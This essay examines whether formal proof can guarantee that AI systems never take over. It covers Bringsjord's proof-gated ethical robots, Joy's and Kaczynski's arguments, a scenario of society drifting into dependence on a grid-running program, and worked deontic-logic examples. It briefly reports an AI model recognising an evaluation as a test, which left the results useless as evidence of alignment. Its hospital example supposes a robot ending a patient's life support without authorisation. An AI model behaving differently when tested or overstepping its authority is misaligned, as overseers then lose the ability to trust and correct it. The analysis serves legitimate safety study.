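# Can formal logic rule out a robot takeover? The optimists, the pessimists and what each must assume

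## The question, the two sides and the terms they use

In 2006 Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, three researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, published *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*. They asked how people can ensure that robots always behave ethically, and how people can know ahead of time that they will. Pessimists, they report, answer "We can't!" Their example is Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who argued in a 2000 essay that humanity cannot keep powerful machines in check. The three researchers write "we're optimists" because they think formal logic offers "a way to preclude doomsday scenarios of malicious robots taking over the world". They propose that a robot should perform an action only when there is a proof that an ethical code permits it. An ethical code is a set of rules, chosen by humans,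 about which actions are permitted, required or forbidden. To make these rules usable in proofs, the researchers write them in a deontic logic, a formal logic with symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition.

A takeover occurs when machines gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The 2006 sentence mentions only malicious robots, but a machine that gained such control while doing some harmless-sounding task would also have taken over, and a guarantee worth having must exclude both cases. Optimists hold that proof can guarantee that powerful machines will not take over, while pessimists hold that nobody can have such a guarantee.

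The optimists, Bringsjord and colleagues, were a little more guarded in their May 2006 preprint. They saw "no reason why the future can't be engineered" to keep the doomsday scenarios out, and said they aimed to maximise the probability that a robot behaves in a certifiably ethical way. But they also wrote that the need for a guarantee grows with the stakes, and the stakes in a takeover are about as high as they can be.

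### Logic, proof and verification in miniature

A formal logic consists of a set of symbols, a grammar for building sentences from them, rules for deriving one sentence from others, and a definition of when a sentence is true. Bringsjord and colleagues give a small example with two premises. The first is Loves(mary, tom), which means "Mary loves Tom". The second is that love is always mutual: for any x and y, if Loves(x, y) then Loves(y, x). It follows that Tom loves Mary. A proof is a finite series of steps from the premises to the conclusion, each of which follows a rule of the logic. Here, putting Mary for x and Tom for y turns the second premise into "if Loves(mary, tom) then Loves(tom, mary)". Since Loves(mary, tom) is the first premise, Loves(tom, mary) follows. Computers handle such steps well. A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs, while a proof checker only checks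 a proof it is given.

The proof fails without the premise that love is mutual. Logicians show this by describing a counter-model, a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. Here, Mary loves Tom but he does not love her. One counter-model is enough to show that a conclusion does not follow from the premises, however plausible it may be.

Engineers apply the same reasoning to machines. A specification states exactly what property they want to prove, such as "the lift's doors are never open while the cabin is moving". A model is a simplified formal description of the machine. In a model of the lift, the cabin either moves or stands still, and the doors are either open or closed, which gives four combinations. The doors can open only when the cabin stands still, and the cabin can start only when the doors are closed. The lift begins at rest with its doors closed.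 From there it can reach "still and open" and "moving and closed", but never "moving and open", because these two rules block every way into that state.

That argument is a complete, if tiny, formal verification: a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Because it works by examining every reachable state, it is also an instance of model checking. (An AI model is something else: a program, usually the product of training on data, that turns inputs into outputs.)

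The proof covers every journey the model allows, but no others. The model does not include a corroded relay that opens the doors between floors, so a passenger could fall even though the theorem is true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants, describes formal verification as providing a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold is called its trusted base. For software, this includes the hardware, the compiler that translates the program into machine code, the proof checker and the specification itself. The specification can be inadequate even when everything else works. The lift's specification, for example, does not cover doors closing on a hand. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*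 (2026) therefore separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?").

Cryptography has examples of the same gap, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) to explain why "provably safe" never means safe without qualification. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that an attacker could undo his encryption only by factoring a very large number, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system would be much easier to break if an attacker tricked the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's proof was correct, but his description of what attackers can do was incomplete. Proofs can also be wrong. Researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security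 proof in 2007, and two years later others broke the scheme and traced the failure to an error in the proof.

### Testing and proof

Despite these gaps, Bringsjord and colleagues insist on proof. They argue that there seem to be only two ways to establish that software deserves trust. One is to run it on test cases and pronounce it trustworthy if it performs well on case after case. The other is to look for a proof that it will behave as expected. They object to testing on logical grounds, since every trial can succeed and the next use can still go wrong. A thousand safe journeys in the lift do not entail that the next will be safe, whereas the proof covers all the journeys in the model.

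Bringsjord (2006) put it more starkly in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, his slides for a talk of the same year: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." Enumerative induction is the step from many successful cases to the next one. He told his audience that logic is the only hope. The preprint's three authors say only that they see no other approach that would work, and they do not claim that none exists.

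The case against relying on tests has grown stronger since. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that tests of AI systems sample particular tasks and conditions, and may leave out the tools, users and permissions that shape what a system does elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes recent AI systems that can recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. When the evaluation firm Apollo Research examined the AI model Claude 4.6, the model expressed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo concluded the results could not give reliable evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

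These points rule out testing as an easy substitute for proof, but they don't make a proof available. MIRI treats proof and testing as complements, and says proof gives more precision than any other method but not certainty. Engineers can still test the parts of the trusted base that no proof covers.

### Five assumptions behind the guarantee

Bringsjord and colleagues do not set out their case as a numbered argument, but an optimist has to assume five things to get from "this robot acts only on proofs" to "robots will not take over the world".

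1. People can write down exactly the behaviour they want to exclude.
2. The machine acts only when there is a proof that the act is permissible.
3. What the proof establishes about the model also holds of the physical machine and the world.
4. This remains true when people change the machine or the machine changes itself.
5. Every machine able to take over has this design.

The first is more demanding than it looks, because the description has to cover series of acts that are harmless individually but harmful in combination, and acts that several machines carry out together. The second calls for a checking layer, a component that checks each act before the machine carries it out. The third involves a world model, the formal description of the machine's surroundings that any proof about consequences depends on.

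The conclusion does follow from all five assumptions together. Under the fifth, any machine able to take over has the required design. Under the second, a machine with that design performs no act without a proof that the act is permissible, and under the first, no combination of permissible acts amounts to a takeover. Under the third, this result holds for the actual machine and its surroundings as well as the model, and under the fourth, it continues to hold over time.

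From any four it does not follow, and a counter-model for each omission shows why.

- Without the first assumption, a code might forbid violence and theft while a machine acquires lasting control through purchases and contracts that the code permits.
- Without the second, the code could be flawless and the machine could act before the checking layer had finished.
- Without the third, a world model might treat an email as a harmless string of characters, when a real email persuades a technician to hand over a password.
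- Without the fourth, a software update could delete the checking layer.
- Without the fifth, a rival firm could build an equally powerful machine that never had one.

The optimist therefore has to defend all five assumptions, and the pessimist needs only one to fail.

People in the debate tend to question different assumptions. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor contrasts proving that software will resist attack with proving that it is no threat to anything else. The second task requires encoding all the ways actions might harm the rest of the world, which is the first assumption in its most demanding form.

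Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes four levels in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the property people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. He thinks the gap between each level and the next is a substantial difficulty. He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that it matches the world closely enough. Dalrymple is more hopeful about the third assumption and suggests in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), a paper for the British research funding agency ARIA, that scientific world models combined with proofs "may be the answer".

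The physicist Max Tegmark, an optimist, addresses the fifth assumption. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) unless it comes with provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. Such a law is one way to meet this assumption, which logic alone cannot do because a firm can decline to use it.

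### What a pessimist has to show

A pessimist who refutes one assumption removes the guarantee but does not show that a takeover is likely. If somebody gives each of the five assumptions a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is at most 50 per cent, the sum of five 10 per cent chances. Since a takeover cannot happen while all five hold, its chance is also at most 50 per cent. This upper limit is a weak guarantee, and it is not a forecast, because the same figures set no minimum above zero. A machine without any proof of safety might never attempt a takeover, or might attempt one and fail.

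The likelihood of a takeover is a separate question that requires evidence about actual systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by 29 national governments, finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's AI capabilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the present case for such scenarios as weakly plausible. It attributes this rating to immature tests and explicitly does not conclude that the risk is low.

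Pessimists also differ in how much they claim. Strong pessimists say that a guarantee is impossible, while weak pessimists say that nobody will achieve one in practice, or in time. The strong claim needs an argument of principle, usually a theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) offers one, concluding that no universal procedure can certify a highly expressive AGI without error or omission and within feasible time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run under the rule "never open the safe". No finite rulebook backed by checkable evidence can clear every program that keeps the rule, although watching will expose every program that breaks it. He writes that this result gives no probability of harm and does not make gatekeeping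 hopeless.

In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) objected that many popular accounts of an earlier theorem of this kind presented it as proof that no one can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. But a theorem about all programs leaves open what engineers can prove about one program that they wrote with proof in mind.

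Weak pessimism rests on facts about cost, scale and time, so progress can overturn it. Hatfield-Dodds, a weak pessimist in this sense, says he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods, but he regards even a small AI model, with a few billion numerical parameters, as far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The 2025 Singapore Consensus likewise holds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, though it allows that the methods could improve. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that few software engineers have ever been able to use verification tools and that the work has been extremely labour-intensive, but suggests that AI systems that write code could make it practical on a large scale. It adds that even then, verification would secure many vulnerable components but not eliminate every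 risk.

Pessimism about proof is also distinct from pessimism about control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary so that it behaves as desired. A bank keeps its cashiers honest with audits and double signatures, without proving a theorem about them. In the same way, someone may doubt that anybody will ever prove a powerful machine safe and still expect people to keep it in check by watching it, restricting its access and switching it off in time. Proof doesn't always bring control either, since a machine might provably follow a code that humans can no longer amend. The 2006 article gives "We can't!" as the pessimists' reply to two questions, how to ensure good behaviour and how to know of it in advance. Someone could accept that reply to the second question but not to the first.

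## Bill Joy's case that powerful machines cannot be kept in check, and Bringsjord's reply

The essay behind the pessimists' "We can't!" is Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", *Wired* magazine's cover story in April 2000. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had already made many of the same predictions. Anderson (2002) recalls that many readers were skeptical of those two because of their enthusiasm, whereas Joy was known for sober analysis. Joy accepted much of what they forecast, but it alarmed him. He also wrote about genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), and Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reports his warning that these fields and robotics together could make humans an endangered species. Bringsjord answered the part about robots and AI.

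### Joy's premises

Joy expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought this would be enough for the human-level machines that Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. Computing power alone doesn't make a machine intelligent, so he also has to assume that somebody will find the right programs.

His next premise is self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot that can build robots may become many. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) quotes his warning of mass destruction "hugely amplified by the power of self-replication". He also takes from Moravec the idea that a species seldom survives an encounter with a superior competitor, so robots could crowd people out without wishing them any harm. *Bill Joy's Fears*, a reply on a personal website, allows that robots might build copies of themselves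 but objects that they cannot repair themselves. This objection has some force against machines made of metal, which need parts and factories, but much less against a program, which anyone can copy to another suitable computer.

Joy's remedy is "relinquishment," which means giving up some lines of research because the knowledge itself is too dangerous. This makes him harder to class as a pessimist. Bringsjord has Joy say "We can't," but relinquishment makes sense only if people can still choose not to build the machines. Joy sees no hope of controlling them once they exist, but he has some hope that people will stop before building them.

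Relinquishment would satisfy the fifth of the optimist's five assumptions, that every machine able to take over has the provably safe design, but only because there would be no machines able to take over. That would require everyone to abstain from building one. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* calls the proposal ethically appalling and predicts that in practice it would bring authoritarian control and still fail.

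MIT Technology Review rejects the proposal for a different reason, arguing that it is arrogant to think human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. This objection counts against Joy's forecast, but at least as much against the optimists, who use world models to try to anticipate effects by logic.

### Losing control through dependence

A long quotation in Joy's essay troubles the optimists more than any other part. Joy found it in a book by Kurzweil and discovered only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, a hostile account of the essay, notes that Joy was disgusted by Kaczynski's tactics but still saw "some merit" in his theory.

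Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Large organised systems of machines then do all the work, and people either keep control of them or let them make all their own decisions.

If people keep control, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to hold it. The elite would no longer need other people's work, so whether those people survived would depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, while a kind one would look after them but leave them about as free as domestic animals.

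In the other case he describes, control passes to the machines gradually, without humanity deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Meanwhile, the decisions needed to keep society running grow more complex, until people can no longer make them. The machines are then in effective control, and people cannot stop them because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

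This would still be a takeover even though people agree to each step, because in the end they may want control back and be unable to get it.

Suppose an electricity company lets a program schedule its power stations. For the first few years, an engineer reviews every schedule. She sometimes overrules the program but usually turns out to be wrong, so the company ends the reviews. Later it stops training engineers to make schedules. Meanwhile, the program balances millions of batteries and solar panels second by second, which no engineer ever learned to do. After twenty years, the company can still switch the program off, but hospitals and waterworks would lose power.

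If that program had the safeguard that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006, it would act only on a proof that the act is permissible. The program has no malice, and it could pass every check, because starting a generator and charging a battery are both permissible. The most damaging step was the company's decision to stop training engineers, which a proof about the program's acts does not cover.

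An optimist could add a rule to the ethical code that the program may run the grid only while a human crew could take over within an hour. This rule might well prevent the drift, and it is more precise than "do not take over". But before each act the program would have to prove something about the crew's skills, so its world model would need reliable facts about them. The surest way to get those facts is to make the crew run the grid occasionally, which costs money and probably means worse schedules for a day. The company would be under the same pressure to delete the rule as it was to stop the training. The rule therefore makes the first assumption, that people can write down what they want to exclude, easier to defend. It makes the third, about whether the model matches the world, and the fourth, about what happens when people change the machine, harder to defend.

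Keeping a person in the loop does not help much either. Bringsjord told his 2006 audience that people must assist the machines with ethical reasoning, "because machines are such dim reasoners". Kaczynski describes the reverse situation, in which people cannot follow the machines' reasoning. People in that position can approve or block a decision, but they can hardly check it.

### Bringsjord's reply

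Bringsjord answered Joy in a keynote lecture at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics, and published a later version, "Ethical robots: the future can heed us", in the journal AI & Society in 2008. He argues only that Joy's defence of pessimism fails where it concerns AI and robotics. He grants that the future may still be dark, but says nobody can know that from Joy's reasoning.

Joy's essay discusses the prospect that people will "download" their minds into machines and so gradually replace themselves. Bringsjord objects that Joy and Moravec both assume persons are ultimately software that can be attached to one body or another, which he calls "a pretty big assumption". He asks readers whether they would undergo the procedure. He says any reassurance would require describing from the outside what it feels like to be him, which many have said is impossible. He admits that someone with an atom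 bomb about to go off beneath them might try the procedure out of desperation, but says this is a different thought experiment.

He also doubts that human-level machines will come. His target is computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computer. He had published several arguments against it before, and in a note to the 2008 paper he adds another:

1. If computationalism is true, the world's best scientists and engineers will succeed in building machines with human cognitive power after *n* years of concerted effort, counting from 1950.
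2. After *n* years they have not succeeded.
3. Therefore computationalism is false.

Bringsjord thinks 50 years is long enough, especially since nobody had yet built a machine that could converse "at the level of a sharp toddler". He adds that his case against Joy does not depend on this argument.

Bringsjord's argument has a gap. The conclusion follows from the premises once *n* has a value, but he claims that there must be some *n* for which the argument is sound, which requires both premises to be true as well. Suppose computationalism is true and the engineers succeed in year 90. The first premise is then false for any *n* below 90, because the engineers have not yet succeeded, and the second is false for any *n* of 90 or more, so no value of *n* works. A reader would therefore already have to know that computationalism is false to know that some *n* works. The first premise also assumes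 that if the mind is a computer, people will be clever enough to work out its program within *n* years.

Bringsjord calls Kaczynski's argument fallacious and reprints the passage in an appendix. The argument does have weak points. Kaczynski says that nobody can guess how self-directing machines might behave, yet he predicts that their decisions will bring better results than human ones. He considers only two outcomes, complete delegation to machines and rule by an elite, although a society could let machines run its power grid and people run its courts. Most importantly, he says that humanity "might" drift into dependence and that a stage "may" come when nobody can make the decisions, so it follows only that people may lose control.

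However, "may" is enough to cause trouble for the optimist, because a counter-model doesn't have to be likely. In Kaczynski's story, with the 2006 safeguard added, every machine acts permissibly under an ordinary ethical code and people still lose control. Bringsjord's objection to the pessimist's argument doesn't prove that people will keep control. Even if he is right that the passage proves nothing about the future, it can still show that permissible acts don't guarantee safety unless the code rules out this gradual loss of control.

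Bringsjord concludes that we should fear what some people may do with robots, not the robots themselves. This is close to Kaczynski's view, since the elite in his passage do harm with machines they control. But Bringsjord's contrast between dangerous people and harmless robots leaves out the drift into dependence on machines, which could happen without anyone intending harm.

### The forecast of 2008 and the machines of 2026

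Bringsjord's toddler comparison no longer supports his second premise. In 2026 the AI model Claude 4.6 spoiled an Apollo Research evaluation by recognising it as a test, which no sharp toddler would do. The premise may survive in its strict form, because people still dispute whether any machine has the full cognitive power of a human being.

Robots have made slower progress with physical work. In October 2026 the robotics news site Robohub reported that humanoid robots can sprint and box, but that no robot system can yet do the whole laundry process reliably, and even folding is a challenge. Someone who doubts that a robot species will soon maintain its own factories can still cite these limits.

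But Kaczynski's mechanism needs less than his opening supposition that machines do everything better than people. Society would come to depend on machines even if they were better only at certain decisions that keep it running. The program in the electricity company doesn't need to be conscious or able to fold a shirt. Bringsjord could therefore be right to doubt downloading and human-level machine minds, and the drift into dependence would still be just as possible.

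Bringsjord does not seem to have treated those doubts as an ordinary forecast. A later speaker biography, in Aarhus University's *Abstract Christioph Bartneck*, reports that he claims to have deduced that the human mind will forever be superior to machines. If the deduction is sound, no result from 2026 can refute it. But it would still be of limited use against Joy, because people can become dependent on a machine whose mind is inferior to theirs in many respects.

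Bill Hibbard, whose paper on super-intelligent machines the 2005 symposium had rejected, thought its participants were looking at the wrong kind of machine. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that nearly all the papers on how to implement machine ethics relied on logic. He said only one discussed learning, and none gave proper attention to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards which actions to take. The rejection gave Hibbard a grievance, but his point about learning looks good in retrospect, because the systems that made the toddler comparison outdated got most of their abilities from training.

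### Control without proof

Bringsjord attacks the reasoning behind Joy's pessimism, while Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, attack his picture of how technology develops. Brown, the director of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published the article in April 2000, the same month as Joy's. They accuse him of tunnel vision, of seeing the technology coming but overlooking the people who can slow it down.

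The main example Brown and Duguid give is nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home and pessimists predicted an apocalypse, but neither happened. Brown and Duguid credit protesters, concerned scientists, worried neighbours of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island plants, government regulators and treaties against proliferation with slowing nuclear development "to a crawl". They saw the same thing starting to happen with genetically modified crops, where Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds and consumers were boycotting products. They also think that alarms like Joy's can help to prevent the dangers described, because society acts once warned.

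All this gives some reason for optimism that powerful machines can be controlled, but it involves no theorem, so it doesn't support the hope of proving that they will be. It is also a weaker claim than the 2006 article made, because slowing a technology does not rule out a disaster.

Brown and Duguid also made a forecast much like Bringsjord's. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, linguistic competence, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. Their argument about social forces doesn't strictly depend on these claims, but the claims made the danger look distant, and the ones about learning and language no longer hold.

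A more serious difficulty is that their social forces might not work against dependence. People resisted nuclear power partly because they had seen the accident at Chernobyl. A slow drift into dependence produces no such accident, and the electricity company's customers get cheaper power every year. Brown and Duguid could reply that Joy has now warned society of the danger, so it can insist on trained engineers and regular practice at running the grid by hand. That seems a reasonable hope as long as the regulators who would have to insist on it can still understand the grid without asking the program.

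## The hospital robots of 2006: acting only on a proof of permission

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a stronger safeguard than oversight by regulators. Their 2006 paper explains how to build a robot that takes an action only if there is a proof that the action is permitted, and applies the method to two robots in an intensive-care unit.

### From an ethical code to a robot's next act

Human overseers first choose an ethical code, and the researchers take no side on which one. Overseers could pick a utilitarian code, which judges acts by how much good they do overall, or a Kantian one, which is based on duties that hold whatever the results. They could also combine the two, using utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and strict duties for mercy killing. A hospital's code would also have to classify each medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

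The researchers use the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 short story, as an example of a simple code. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or the Second.

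The overseers then translate the code into formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues thought that for the foreseeable future nobody could simply hand a robot Asimov's laws in English and tell it to comply. Language models now accept instructions in English, but a theorem prover still needs formulas, because a proof needs premises with an exact meaning. For the First Law, the researchers sketch this one:

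∀x∀y∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊖x ¬p))

The sign ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and ⊖x means "x ought to see to it that". So for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not come about.

This formula gives every robot a duty to prevent every injury to every human, including injuries in cities it has never visited. Van Berkel and Lyon's *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* sets out a later logic of the same family, in which an agent ought to see to something only if it can. Under that axiom, a single injury that a robot cannot prevent makes the formula contradictory. Somebody also has to define "injurious" so that it covers a stabbing but not a surgeon's incision. The 2006 paper only sketches the formula, because the formula needs a more expressive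 logic than the hospital example does.

The overseers add general truths to the formal code, such as the rule that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third. They also add facts about the site, such as the hospital's floor plan. The code, general truths and local facts are the premises, and the robot needs a proof from them that each meaningful act is permissible.

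The researchers want people to be able to read the proofs. Many theorem provers use a technique called resolution, whose output hardly anyone can follow. The researchers therefore prefer natural deduction, in which you suppose something, see what follows and then draw the conclusion, as mathematicians do. They also want the proofs explained in ordinary English for the overseers.

Sometimes the prover will produce no result. The robot then pauses and consults humans, who settle the matter with an interactive reasoning system. This program lets them query theorem provers and reason about the answers.

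How often this happens depends on how the code treats acts it doesn't mention. In deontic logic an act is permissible when there is no obligation to refrain from it, but failing to find such an obligation does not prove that none exists. If the code covers ventilators and drugs but not windows, the robot has to call someone before it opens a window. Overseers could stop these calls with a rule that whatever the code does not forbid is permissible, but this would also permit every harmful act that nobody thought to forbid.

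The researchers want proofs of two general conditions, whatever code the overseers choose:

- **Permission:** robots take only permissible actions.
- **Duty:** robots perform all relevant obligatory actions, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

The permission condition alone would let a robot stand in a corner while a patient screamed, as long as the code did not forbid standing there. The duty condition requires the robot to fetch the morphine. The exception covers cases like two patients needing the same robot at once. Suspending action until a human answers fits the permission condition better than the duty condition, because a waiting robot does nothing forbidden but may leave a duty undone.

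### Two robots, two patients and four codes

Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, writes ○P for "it ought to be the case that P". Knowing that a patient ought to receive a painkiller doesn't settle who ought to bring it. In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) developed an operator for what a particular agent ought to do, and argued that it works better than reading "the agent ought to do this" as "it ought to be the case that the agent does this". Bringsjord and colleagues use a later version of his logic. It is decidable, which means that a procedure can always determine correctly whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

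They set their example in 2020, then fourteen years in the future. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but suffers extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. Each robot could do something bad:

- *term*: R1 ends H1's life support without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die fairly soon.
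- *delay*: R2 delays H2's painkiller to save the hospital money.

The overseers have four candidate codes, J, O, J* and O*. In the formulas below, ⊖R1 means "R1 ought to see to it that", and ⊖R2 means the same for R2.

- J → ⊖R1 term. If J is in force, R1 ought to end H1's life support. This is a harsh utilitarian code.
- O → ⊖R2 ¬delay. If O is in force, R2 ought to see to it that the painkiller is not late.
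- (J* → J) ∧ (J* → ⊖R2 delay). J* includes J, and adds that R2 ought to delay the painkiller.
- (O* → O) ∧ (O* → ⊖R1 ¬term). O* includes O, and adds that R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support continues.

The preprint's English description of J* assigns the delay to R1, while the formula assigns it to R2. The mistake is harmless here, but a proof checker could not have caught it, because the checker works only on the formula. In a real hospital, the overseers might approve the English description and install a formula with a different meaning.

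The outcomes need one more sign: ΔR1 means "R1 sees to it that". A plus marks a good outcome, a minus marks a bad one, and exclamation marks make it better or worse. From best to worst, the outcomes are:

- (ΔR1 ¬term ∧ ΔR2 ¬delay) → (+!!). H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug on time.
- (ΔR1 ¬term ∧ ΔR2 delay) → (−). H1 stays on life support but H2 suffers.
- (ΔR1 term ∧ ΔR2 ¬delay) → (−!). R1 kills H1, while H2 gets the drug on time.
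- (ΔR1 term ∧ ΔR2 delay) → (−!!). R1 kills H1 and H2 suffers.

For each code C, the researchers then asked whether C ⊢ (+!!), meaning whether the best outcome (+!!) can be proved from the code together with the other premises. The answer is yes only for O*.

| Code in force | What the robots ought to do | Outcomes left open if they obey | Does (+!!) follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | (−!) or (−!!) | No |
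| O | R2 gives the drug on time | (+!!) or (−!) | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support, R2 delays the drug | (−!!) | No |
| O* | R1 continues life support, R2 gives the drug on time | (+!!) | Yes |

The answer "no" covers two situations. Under J and J*, obedient robots make the best outcome impossible. Under O, they might still reach it, but O imposes no duty on R1, so nothing in the code stops R1 from ending H1's life. This is useful to discover because O looks humane and contains no bad rule, so an overseer who read it quickly might well approve it.

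The proof for O* is short:

1. Suppose O* is in force.
2. O* includes O, so O is in force too.
3. By O, R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not late: ⊖R2 ¬delay.
4. By O*, R1 ought to see to it that life support continues: ⊖R1 ¬term.
5. The robots do what they ought to do: ΔR2 ¬delay and ΔR1 ¬term.
6. By the formula for the best outcome, (+!!) follows.

The ethical choice comes before any of these steps. Horty's operator rests on dominance: roughly, one choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever everybody else does, and sometimes better. If the pluses and minuses rank outcomes by value, punctual delivery dominates delay for R2, because it turns (−) into (+!!) if R1 behaves well and (−!!) into (−!) if R1 does not. Likewise, continuing life support dominates ending it for R1. The duties in O* therefore follow from how the researchers ranked the outcomes. Somebody who counted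 the five people waiting for organs might rank them differently and arrive at J, and the theorem prover would work just as well with J.

### The assumption that the robots obey

The whole proof depends on line 5, which the researchers assume without proof. The assumption is that each robot meets all its "stringent" obligations, written ⊖(⊖P) → ΔP. If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, then it does see to P. In the researchers' example of the doubled "ought", you may simply be obliged to arrive at a meeting on time, but the obligation is more demanding if you ought to see to it that you have that obligation.

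However, the codes contain only single oughts. O* gives ⊖R1 ¬term, but the assumption applies only to ⊖R1(⊖R1 ¬term), so the proof needs a further step from the single ought to the double one. The paper leaves this step to human oversight and the interactive reasoning system, and hints that the formula resembles a theorem of modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility), by which whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.

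Van Berkel and Lyon list axioms that let us fill the gap, at least in their version of the logic. They use □ for what is settled at a given moment, whatever anyone chooses, and ◇ for what is possible at that moment.

1. Start with a single obligation, ⊖P.
2. Whatever is the case is possible, so ◇⊖P.
3. An obligation that is possible at a moment is settled at that moment, so □⊖P.
4. An agent ought to see to whatever is settled, so ⊖(⊖P).

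The proof now works, but if every obligation is stringent, assuming that robots meet their stringent obligations means assuming that they meet all of them. Apart from the exception for ties and conflicts, that is the duty condition, one of the two things the method was supposed to prove about the robots.

Deontic logic cannot supply obedience by itself. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, point out that what is necessary is true, but what is obligatory may not be, since people leave parking fines unpaid. The logic of van Berkel and Lyon guarantees only that an agent can do what it ought to do. Without the obedience assumption, the answer for O* is also "no", because there is a counter-model in which O* is in force and R1 ought to keep H1 alive, but R1 unplugs her. The hospital-robot researchers conclude that under O* "neither robot can perform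 a misdeed", but their proof shows only that obedient robots would not commit either of these two misdeeds.

Engineers still have to show that the robots obey. They have to establish that no signal reaches R1's motors without going through the prover, that the prover has no bugs, and that O* is the code actually installed. They also have to connect the word "term" to events in the ward. H1 is due to come off life support gradually, so R1 will sometimes turn the ventilator down for good reasons. The same turn of the dial could wean her or kill her, depending on the condition of her lungs that day. R1 has to learn their condition from sensors, and the proof does not cover a loose sensor.

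The researchers implemented and demonstrated the logic, and they explain how to check the example with any standard theorem prover. This is good evidence that a computer can do the reasoning, but they did not test it on robots in a hospital.

### When somebody has already broken a rule

The researchers name three problems that threaten the method. One is that the permission and duty conditions give no guidance once someone has failed in a duty, and humans will fail in theirs even if robots never do. The researchers illustrate this with a hospital version of a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

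Standard deontic logic adds two axioms about obligation to ordinary propositional logic. The first, ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q), means that if P → Q is obligatory and P is obligatory, then Q is obligatory. The second, ○P → ¬○¬P, means that P and its negation cannot both be obligatory. The logic has two rules of inference. Q follows from P and P → Q, and anything provable from the axioms alone is obligatory.

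Let s stand for "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to perform it". The story has four premises:

1. ○s. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He doesn't perform it.

All four can be true together, and the researchers would bet that some hospital has seen such a case. But a contradiction follows in four steps:

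5. ○s → ○t, from line 2 by the axiom about P bringing Q with it.
6. ○t, from lines 5 and 1. Jones ought to tell the patient.
7. ○¬t, from lines 3 and 4. Jones ought not to tell the patient.
8. ¬○¬t, from line 6 by the axiom about opposites. This contradicts line 7.

Line 6 derives one duty from another, based on what ideally ought to happen, while line 7 derives a duty from what Jones actually did. Each step seems reasonable on its own.

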